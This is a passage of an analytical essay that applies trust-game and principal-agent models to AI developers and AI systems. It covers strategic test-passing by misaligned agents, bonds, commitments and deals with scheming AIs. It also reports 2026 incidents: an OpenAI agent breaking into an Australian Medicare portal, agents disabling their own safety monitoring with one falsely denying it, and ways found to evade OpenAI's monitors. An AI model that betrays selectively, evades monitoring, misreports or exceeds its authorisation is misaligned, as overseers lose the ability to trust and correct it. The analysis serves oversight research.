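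If the agent can remember earlier tests, the principal could instead keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this also works if the principal can commit to its plan, but that the tests are useless otherwise. This is because at some point the agent would be certain to betray, and a principal that had planned to trust it at that point would change its mind.

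Passing even a very large number of tests can be weaker evidence of alignment than it looks. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) considers a coding assistant that starts with a 50% chance of being misaligned and goes through 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. If misaligned assistants betrayed at a fixed rate of 1%, passing every test would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant chooses its own rate and gains nothing from honest work, it does best by betraying about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it betrays about ten times in real use. An assistant that passes therefore still has a 27% chance of being misaligned.

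The tests can still work if the agent has some idea of whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will expose nearly every misaligned agent, provided that anything the agent sees in real use could also appear in a test. If real use sometimes contains signs that no test could reproduce, a misaligned agent may misbehave only when it sees them, and more tests won't help. No number of tests can expose harm that the principal wouldn't recognise, either.

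## Binding the principal or the agent in advance

Under the myopic rule, the principal forgives an agent as soon as doing so benefits the principal. Hidden dates and self-enforcing exclusions work within that rule. The principal could also avoid following the rule by binding itself in advance, or it could ask the agent to put something at risk.

### What commitment is worth

Commitment helps the principal most when the record of the agent's conduct is incomplete. Suppose the principal sees exactly what happened in the last three periods and nothing earlier. Under the myopic rule, the exclusion of agents that failed unravels, so there is no trust and the principal gets 0. If the principal could commit to refusing any agent that failed in those three periods, the agent would honour trust, and the principal's total would be 8.91 at a discount factor of 0.9. With a complete history, or with labels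 that hide the dates, exclusion is self-enforcing and the principal gets the same 8.91 without commitment.

To get the 8.91, the principal must accept a loss after each failure. At the start of an exclusion, the principal's total is 6.50, which is 2.41 less than if it forgave the agent and started afresh.

Commitment makes rewards possible too. When both sides know a contract will end after twelve weeks, there is normally no trust. Suppose the principal promises a bonus of 2.34, due a week after the contract ends, and that any failure ends the contract and forfeits the bonus. In week 12 the agent gives up 2 by honouring trust, and a 95% chance of 2.34 a week later is worth just enough to make up for that. In earlier weeks it has even more to lose. The principal's total is then about 5.5 instead of 0. The promise has to be binding, because once the work is finished the principal would rather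 keep the money.

A bonus for a single job would not be worth offering. It would have to be about 2.1, and an honest agent would earn it 95% of the time, so the principal would spend about 2 to gain 1. The bonus at the end of the contract is cheaper because the agent risks losing the same money in each of the twelve weeks.

In the model of *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), contracts that motivate the agent more also cost the principal more to honour, and the principal is more tempted to renege when the agent does more.

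### Bonds and escrow

With a bond, the agent deposits an amount B in escrow with a third party and loses it if the job fails. In a single play, B has to be at least about 2.1, the same as the fine that would deter betrayal, but nobody has to collect the bond from the agent afterwards.

The bond can be smaller if the agent also has future trust to lose. Let T be the largest temptation that an exclusion would deter by itself. The bond then has to be at least

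B = (g − T) / (1 − λ − λT),

where g is the temptation and λ the rate of involuntary failure.

| Exclusion after a failure | Bond needed | Principal's total if it keeps forfeited bonds | Principal's total if someone else gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 11.05 | 10.00 |
| 1 period | 1.30 | 10.19 | 9.57 |
| 2 periods | 0.58 | 9.48 | 9.21 |
| 3 periods | 0 | 8.91 | 8.91 |

The principal does best with the largest bond, because it then never has to turn away an honest agent that had an accident. The agent's total is about 8.9 in every row. A customer known to come back within days, as Lemkin did, should use the first row, since the smaller bonds work only if the customer actually excludes the agent.

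Both sides have to believe that the escrow holder will pay the right party. A principal that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to lie, because calling a good job a failure would earn it 2.1, more than the job itself. Someone other than the principal should decide what counts as a failure, or forfeited bonds should go to a third party, such as a charity.

Bonds also become expensive when misconduct is hard to detect or the stakes are high. The single-play bond doubles to about 4.2 if only half of all failures are detected, and rises to 21 if the job is ten times the usual size. A small developer may not have that much to deposit, and an AI system has no assets of its own, so its developer would have to post the bond.

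*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a kind of collateral, which an agent puts at risk to make its promises believable. This works only if principals actually turn away agents with bad reputations, whereas an agent that breaks a promise can lose money held in escrow even if every principal keeps working with it.

### Fixed rules, outside judges and revenge

A principal can write its exclusion rule into a contract, a statute or software. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) contrasts legal contracts, which need a third party to enforce them, with smart contracts, which are programs that run when predetermined conditions are met. A customer could set up software that suspends an agent's access for three weeks after any data loss.

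The agent has to believe that the customer won't switch the access back on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users may be able to circumvent commitment devices, depending on how they work. One remedy is for the customer to post a bond too, and lose part of it whenever it readmits the agent early. Early trust is worth 1 per period to a myopic principal that expects good behaviour, so a penalty slightly above 1 would be enough. Another weakness is that software needs a trigger it can measure, and it can't measure whether the agent acted in bad faith.

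A principal can also use a fixed rule to threaten to take a decision away from the agent permanently. Martellini and Menzio study a principal that delegates hiring to a biased agent. Under the best rule the principal can commit to, the agent's choices change the probability that the agent will lose control of hiring. If the agent loses control, the principal takes over permanently and hires every applicant. The principal needs commitment because it would hardly choose that outcome for its own sake.

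Another option is to give the decision to someone who gains nothing from resuming trust, such as an independent board. For this to work, the agent must believe that the board will hold firm and that the principal cannot overrule or replace it. United States debarment partly fails the second condition because agency heads can make exceptions. The board may also come to share the principal's interests, particularly if the principal pays for it.

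The last device is a known willingness to retaliate even when doing so hurts oneself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the example of two drivers heading for a collision, one of whom tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the car, so the other has to swerve. In the trust game, suppose the principal can reduce the agent's payoff by 2.1 by suing or publicising what happened, but doing so reduces the principal's own payoff by 1. A calculating principal wouldn't retaliate, since that wouldn't undo the damage. A principal known to retaliate every time would deter betrayal even if the game were played only once. It would have to retaliate only after accidents, so its average payoff would be 0.95 instead of 0.

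A principal with a longer future could do the same by occasionally ending the relationship permanently. In the running example, permanently excluding the agent after about one failure in four, chosen at random, is enough to deter betrayal. But the agent must believe the principal would do this, and any principal can claim that it would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that the ability to make credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship. A principal could use the same credible threats against an honest agent.

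### Future freedom as a reward

A principal that cannot commit may still be able to reward good behaviour for a time. *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018) models a principal that depends on an agent to judge which projects are worth financing. Each period, the principal either freezes spending or lets the agent decide. The agent wants to adopt every project, but the principal wants only the good ones.

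The principal gets the agent to pass up a bad project today by letting it adopt some bad ones later. Suppose the agent gets 1 from any project and has a discount factor of 0.9. To make up for a project it passes up today, it needs an extra 1.11 next period or 1.23 the period after. The promised reward must therefore grow the longer the principal delays it. The principal can keep its promise only by tolerating bad projects, so it will break the promise once continuing the relationship is worth less to it than a freeze. The agent knows this, so the principal can credibly promise only a limited reward.

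Lipnowski and Ramos find that the best equilibria are budgets with two phases, in which the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. As the organisation matures, it earns less revenue but a higher yield. In models where the principal has more power to commit, the pattern is usually reversed, and the agent's rewards come late. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, also find a decline over time. In their repeated trust game between a firm's owner and an employee, the owner cannot see whether her preferred project is available, and her profits fall as the firm becomes more rigid.

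### When refusal isn't credible

In *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, Li (2023) reaches a much worse result for the principal. Only the agent knows which projects are feasible. Each period, the principal announces which projects it will permit, and the agent either picks a feasible one from that list, which ends the game, or stays silent. If the agent is patient enough, the only equilibrium outcome is that the principal permits every project immediately and the agent picks its favourite feasible one.

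Suppose a government and a developer have to agree on one of two release plans. The cautious plan is worth 0.8 to the government and 0.6 to the developer, while the fast plan is worth 0.2 to the government and 0.9 to the developer. There is an 80% chance that both plans are feasible, a 10% chance that only the cautious one is, and a 10% chance that only the fast one is.

The government would like to permit only the cautious plan. But if the developer says nothing for one period, the government will conclude that the cautious plan is infeasible and permit the fast one, because 0.2 is better than 0. A developer that could carry out either plan gets 0.81 by waiting one period for the fast plan and 0.6 by accepting the cautious plan now, so it waits. The government has then only delayed the fast plan, and would have done better to permit both plans from the start. Li shows that if the government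 held out for longer, agreement would become less and less likely until the government preferred to give in.

| What the government can commit to | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 |
| Permitting only the cautious plan, for ever | 0.72 |
| Permitting only the cautious plan for four periods, then both | 0.73 |
| Knowing exactly which plans are feasible, for comparison | 0.74 |

The four-period version assumes both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. The developer will not wait that long for the fast plan, because by then it would be worth only 0.59. Li proves that a very patient principal that can commit to such a schedule gets almost as much as if it knew which projects were feasible.

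Two differences in the assumptions explain why Lipnowski and Ramos's principal does so much better than Li's. Their principal faces a new project every period, so it can use future decisions to reward restraint today, while Li's game ends with the first project. Li's principal also prefers any project to none, so it can never credibly refuse them all, whereas Lipnowski and Ramos's principal prefers a freeze to bad projects. If their principal expects the agent to adopt everything and the average project loses money, a freeze is its best choice even without commitment.

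The ordinary trust game is closer to Lipnowski and Ramos's model, since the principal loses 4 if it is betrayed and nothing if it refuses to trust. Li's result applies to a one-time choice among acceptable options where the agent controls the information, as when a developer tells a regulator that the safer design can't be built. It does not mean that a principal will end up trusting an agent that it expects will betray it.

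The order of moves matters as well. In *The Art of Waiting* (Mallick and Teoman, 2023), the agent proposes projects and the principal accepts or rejects them. The agent again has a reason to hold back the projects that the principal likes, but under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which the principal does as well as it would with commitment. By contrast, *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) points out that in a single round, a principal without commitment has to take the best project on offer, so the agent proposes only its own favourite.

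### Trading with AI systems

Some researchers have proposed making binding deals with AI systems themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems with their own goals should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They focus on systems of roughly human-level ability, which could do great harm but would take a risk by attacking humans.

In one model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 5,000 if they attack and the other side doesn't, and 1,000 if both attack. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts for goods and services are small enough to enforce, and each one earns both sides 3. After 1,667 such trades, each side has earned more than it could have by attacking.

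That total ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally only increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9, the series is worth 30, and no number of trades would be enough. If the two sides trade every day, 0.9994 allows for about a 20% chance each year that trade will end, so the requirement isn't absurd. Even if it is met, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading.

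The AI also has to keep needing what humans sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that it might, even if it becomes better than people at everything. For example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves $200 by paying an accountant $300. Mohseni (2026) replies in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that human work must be valuable enough to the AI, not just have some value. If an AI that cares nothing for people can produce 80% of its output without them, it will give up at most 20% of its resources to keep them working. If people need 25% to be as well off as they were before AI, trade cannot give them that.

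Trade restrains an AI only while future trade is worth more to it than attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein exclude from their analysis AIs so powerful that they may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

### Paying an AI to reveal itself

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, proposes paying AIs that are secretly misaligned but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In return, an AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew of. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

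In effect, the escrow is a bond that the AI doesn't have to fund. Suppose taking control would be worth 100 to the AI and it has a 1% chance of succeeding, so refusing the deal is worth 1. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will pay, the payment has to be worth at least 2. If the payment comes ten periods later and the AI's discount factor is 0.9, that rises to about 5.7. But if the AI had a 50% chance of taking control, even an immediate payment would have to be worth 100, as much as control itself. The proposal can therefore be affordable for early AIs but not for later ones that are more likely to succeed in taking control.

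This deal reverses the usual roles, because the AI acts first and has to trust people to pay. Redwood Research considers human credibility the main bottleneck. AIs already have reasons to doubt people, since some users around 2024 promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying, and developers can train false beliefs into their models. The foundation helps because the AI mainly has to trust the foundation's trustees, not the developer. But an AI is not a legal person, so binding the trustees to serve it may be difficult.

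*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company may have no authority to promise resources on behalf of later governments, and that people could seize whatever the AI had received. It recommends payments that the AI can verify soon and nobody can take back. Such payments would work best in exchange for things people can check immediately, such as evidence of misalignment. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to trade for, because people could usually check only afterwards whether the AI had kept it.

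### The superintelligence objection

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against any deal in which people let an AI become superintelligent in return for a share of the future. The AI probably won't value promises for their own sake, and once it is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

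Under the incentive constraint, an agent honours trust only if the temptation to betray it is no greater than what the agent stands to lose. If nobody can exclude the AI, sue it or keep its deposit, it has nothing to lose, and even a tiny temptation is enough to make it betray that trust. A bond or a record of kept promises makes no difference if the AI can take the bond and ignore the record.

An AI that kept promises by nature would be an exception, but people would have to recognise it beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program that cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with it. Two superintelligences might be able to inspect each other in a similar way, but people cannot yet inspect an AI well enough to know what it would do after becoming far more capable. A young AI could be wrong about that itself. As with a treacherous turn, the trust threshold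 would be close to 1.

The objection is much weaker against a deal in which the AI delivers first, while people can still withhold payment. If it reveals a security flaw today, people can fix the flaw whatever the AI does later. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. But Redwood Research also hopes to buy conduct that people can verify only much later. It expects the AI to comply partly because the AI will be paid only if people remain in control. That incentive disappears if the AI comes to expect more from a takeover than from the payment.

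Retaliation could in principle give even a powerful AI something to lose. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI values if it took over. This would work only if the AI could not disable the system and valued those resources more than what it could gain by taking over. Mohseni points out that a fixed threat matters less as the AI becomes able to produce more, and recommends agreeing on any commitments while people can still halt development. Once they no longer can, a law would protect people only if it could be enforced against the AI. Mohseni expects that enforcement would require either another AI, whose own goals would then matter, or a constraint built into the first one.

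## Applying the procedure to AI developers

The procedure is for principals that cannot punish, so the first step in applying it to a real developer is to check whether punishment is still impossible. By late 2026, that was only partly true.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher contrasts the maximum penalty with Anthropic's revenue, which was nearing $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

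The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The fines apply only to intentional or negligent breaches.

Either fine deters less if violations are hard to detect. If one violation in ten is detected, the Californian penalty deters only violations worth less than $100,000 to the developer, and the European one only those worth less than $60 million. There is also little enforcement to judge by. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and Gallagher describes apparent breaches by several companies without reporting a fine for any of them.

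The European Commission's fines are therefore close to a real punishment, but customers can neither impose nor collect them. Australia had no such law for AI developers when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Then it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

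Most of the dates below come from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (Australian time) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
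| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses it publicly | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 144 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test runs, after other OpenAI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology company. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent in this breach reached personal information. Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

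### What each part says about future conduct

The breach itself is mainly evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests. It was an involuntary failure for the developer, since nobody at the company chose to enter the portal, but OpenAI had made such failures more likely by choosing to give an agent with reduced safeguards live internet access. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The running example uses a 5% accident rate, but an estimate for agents like these would have to start much higher.

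The delay is better evidence about the company's intentions. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but for at least the next 29 it knew and did not tell the victim. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports his explanation for the choice of inbox, which was that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact.

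Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. A developer that wanted to hide the breach could probably have done so, and this counts in OpenAI's favour. The table gives invented probabilities for what reliable developers and opportunists would do after finding such a breach.

| What the developer does | Reliable developer | Opportunist | Belief that it is reliable, starting from 0.90 |
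|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the victim within days | 70% | 20% | 0.97 |
| Tells the victim weeks later | 25% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Stays silent, and the breach comes out anyway | 5% | 60% | 0.43 |

On these guesses, a late report is almost no evidence either way. A more suspicious principal might think opportunists are twice as likely as reliable developers to report late. Its belief that the developer is reliable would fall to 0.82, and q, calculated as in the earlier Bayesian example, would fall to 0.91. This q is still above the running example's threshold of 0.8.

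Repeated delays would be more serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki, and cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks without saying so. For the suspicious principal, a second late report lowers q to 0.85 and a third lowers it to 0.76, at which point the principal should stop trusting the developer. This assumes that each delay was a separate decision. If one slow procedure caused them all, the later delays add little evidence, and replacing the procedure should help.

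The first notice may also have been inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but EconoTimes reports that the company later said the model had obtained some. If so, four weeks of fact-finding had not been enough to get an important point right, and Australia would have lost very little by getting an earlier, less complete warning.

Some of OpenAI's promised changes are better evidence than others. It has blocked live internet access in the affected research environments, which makes a repeat less likely whatever the company's intentions. It has also promised to notify victims immediately, but it doesn't have to act on that promise until the next breach, and outsiders can check it only if they find the breach themselves. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) lists two further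 measures, more monitoring during training and a review of tests back to November 2025. OpenAI put the cost of its review of possible incidents at more than $500,000 a day, so two days of it cost at least as much as the largest Californian penalty for one violation.

In late September the company also cancelled the release of a new model because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. Cancelling a release sacrifices more than apologizing does, so it is stronger evidence. But the company cancelled it within days of Albanese's announcement, when both a reliable developer and an opportunist would want to look careful. It will be more informative to see how quickly the company reports a breach in a year when nobody is asking.

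### What Australia could withhold, and what it did

In the trust game, a principal can avoid the loss by refusing to trust. Australia couldn't have avoided its loss this way, because it had not given OpenAI's agent access to the portal, and cutting all ties with the company would not have kept the agent out. The government could lower its potential loss only by securing its own systems. It ordered departments to review outdated systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Like the backup in the earlier examples, this limits the damage.

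Australia could withhold future business. OpenAI had launched a national programme there in December 2025 to support AI infrastructure and train workers (OpenAI, 2025). AI companies also need approval for data centres, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had brought those approvals under closer scrutiny.

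The government mostly chose to cooperate. It opened a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce whose remit included possible law enforcement action. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommended working with a taskforce that OpenAI had set up in Australia and exploring staff exchanges with AI companies. The review called OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and its later engagement constructive. A principal following the myopic rule would reason in roughly the same way.

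The review also advised encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". Having more business in the country gives a developer more to lose there, but it also makes expelling the developer more harmful to the country. Suppose OpenAI's Australian business doubles in value and the government becomes a third as likely to cut it off. OpenAI's expected loss from misconduct then falls by a third, which reduces the government's leverage. The advice works only if the government has a penalty it would still be willing to use, such as a fine.

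In November the Australian government announced that it would create a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it would be able to impose "significant penalties" on developers that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these call for officials to consider a reporting duty but don't create one or set a start date. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

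### Making it worthwhile to report

Almost everything OpenAI suffered in Australia resulted from its email. If it had stayed silent, it would probably have faced no hearing or news coverage, and other developers will have noticed this.

A developer gains by reporting a breach if

cost of reporting ≤ chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it.

If a hidden breach has a 10% chance of coming out, the developer must lose ten times as much by being caught as by owning up. The planned penalty for slow reporting would help. The review also suggests a crime of "failure to prevent" harmful conduct by an AI model, which could discourage reporting because a company that reported a breach might be handing prosecutors evidence for a charge. The offence would spare companies that had taken reasonable steps, but a company would often be unsure whether its steps would count. Lighter treatment for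 prompt reports would reduce the problem.

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to publish its own record of its agents' misbehavior. Fortune counted 19 cases published by 16 October, most from May or June. On 20 October the company described two more, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied doing so.

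A long list of incidents may show only that a company has searched thoroughly. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases elsewhere, all in tests connected to the internet by mistake. A customer comparing the two companies would need to know how many agent runs each had examined and how closely.

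### Promises kept, reinterpreted and rewritten

Developers have also set safety rules for themselves, which principals can read as promises about future conduct. Developers' record of keeping those promises in 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts for its users. Either way, customers learned of the exception only when xAI used it, so they have little basis for predicting what other exceptions it will make.

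xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. One score proves nothing, but it is what one would expect from the sellers in Pei's model, who behave exactly as well as their buyers require.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high capability in cybersecurity, and the framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

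Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. It then updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had conducted additional ones.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released the same month, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company did not feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark, who quotes his remarks more fully, proposes an industry regulator modeled on stock exchanges.

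Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rule had put the company under great pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. A bond whose holder keeps the money has the same problem, because the party that decides whether the condition is met has a stake in the answer.

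Anthropic's promise to pause was always going to be hard to keep. The company alone would have borne the losses from stopping while its competitors carried on, and it had staked nothing that it would forfeit by breaking the promise. Customers were therefore relying on a commitment that Anthropic did not have the power to make. By withdrawing the promise before breaking it, the company at least gave them accurate information. They should now predict its conduct from its present incentives and the new policy, and treat its record under the old policy as weaker evidence.

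Gallagher is more critical. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law. This framework had no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Anthropic's more detailed commitments stayed in its voluntary policy, where breaking them carries no legal penalty.

### Whether anyone withdrew trust

These changes do not seem to have driven many customers away. Around the time of the February disputes, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year and OpenAI's value at $730 billion. These figures don't show what the companies would have earned if they had kept every promise, but they are hard to reconcile with a mass departure of customers. Pearlman cites a poll in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but it dates from August, before the Medicare breach became public, so it cannot measure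 the reaction to the breach.

Customers might not be able to do much even if they cared. In *Trust or Check?*, a small share of careful users can keep developers acting safely, but only if those users can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Few customers could have tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the right safeguards, and switching to a competitor would have meant choosing another company from the same list.

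In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. This withdrawal of trust had nothing to do with a broken safety promise.

### Protecting oneself or retaliating

Two courts, applying different laws, reached different conclusions about the government's treatment of Anthropic. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence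 its models was a security risk.

The appeals court's reasoning is close to the myopic rule. A military buyer may reasonably expect a larger loss from trusting a supplier that can alter a model the military depends on and has said it objects to some uses. The California court was concerned with a different motive, punishing a company for what it had said. Federal purchasing rules make the same distinction, allowing agencies to exclude contractors to protect the government but not to punish them.

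Excluding a supplier can both punish it and guard against a risk, and officials who want revenge can usually find a risk to cite. One way to tell the motives apart is to check whether the government treats other suppliers with the same power in the same way. Any developer that updates its own models can influence them, so a policy based purely on that risk would not single out one company. The government could answer that Anthropic's stated objections made the company more likely to use that power. But then Anthropic's speech is part of the evidence of risk, which makes it very hard to distinguish precaution from punishment for that speech.

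On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Other developers could conclude from the dispute that a company can lose government business by stating its limits in advance. They may then keep their own limits private, which would leave their customers knowing less about how they will behave.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

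When punishment is weak, a principal can still improve its estimate of q by getting information the developer does not control. Two arrangements from late 2026 are meant to provide such information.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

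The first deadline is easy to check, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Meeting it would be weak evidence of good conduct, since hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size. The audits will be only as informative as the standards behind them, and the companies will hire their auditors before those standards are due. Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic's thin legal framework applies here too, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed an undemanding rule will probably find that it did.

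Embedded assessors can learn more because they work inside the company. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

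Access of this kind had already exposed weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, after two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No customer could have discovered this gap in monitoring, and it matters for incidents like the Medicare breach, which happened during internal training and evaluation.

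Assessors would also make hiding a breach riskier. If they caught half of the breaches that would otherwise stay secret, the chance of discovery in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 55%. Being caught would then have to be only 1.8 times as bad for a developer as reporting, instead of ten times. Even a government reluctant to expel the company could impose a penalty of that size.

That benefit depends on what the assessors may look at and publish. In November METR assessed how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, but readers of the published assessment have to trust METR for much of what it reports. The companies also granted this access voluntarily. A developer that expected a damaging report could narrow the next agreement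 or let it lapse, so principals should treat a sudden loss of access as evidence against the developer, even if no report explains it.

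## Applying the procedure to AI systems

The threat of losing trust has some force against a developer, which loses revenue when customers leave, but an AI system does not collect that revenue. Much of the procedure still works for AI systems, because the trust threshold depends on the principal's own payoffs and q is a prediction of conduct, whatever its cause. But the results on incentives assume an agent that weighs today's temptation against the trust it could lose later, and an AI system may not do that. AI systems also run as many copies of one model, and developers can replace or retrain them.

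### Whether the system has anything to lose

In the running example, even permanent exclusion deters betrayal only if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.70. A language model that keeps no memory of a finished task and gains nothing from the next one effectively has a discount factor of zero, so no length of exclusion would deter it. It also may not be tempted in the usual sense, because it does what its training has made likely, and a fault in training can produce misconduct that benefits nobody.

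For an AI system that doesn't plan ahead, the record is useful only as evidence of how it will behave. It is better evidence than usual, because the system has no reason to behave well on small jobs to get larger ones.

Other systems act as if future trust matters to them. A developer may have trained a model to keep users engaged, a user may have given it a long-term goal, or it may have acquired goals that require continued access. The incentive results then apply, including those about agents that wait for a large stake before betraying trust. Proposals to make deals with AI systems also assume that the systems value what people could give them later. A principal often can't tell which kind of system it has, so it should count on exclusion as a deterrent only if it has evidence that the system responds to it. Whenever the stake is large, the principal should also allow for the possibility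 that the system has behaved well only while waiting for such an opportunity.

### Many copies, one type

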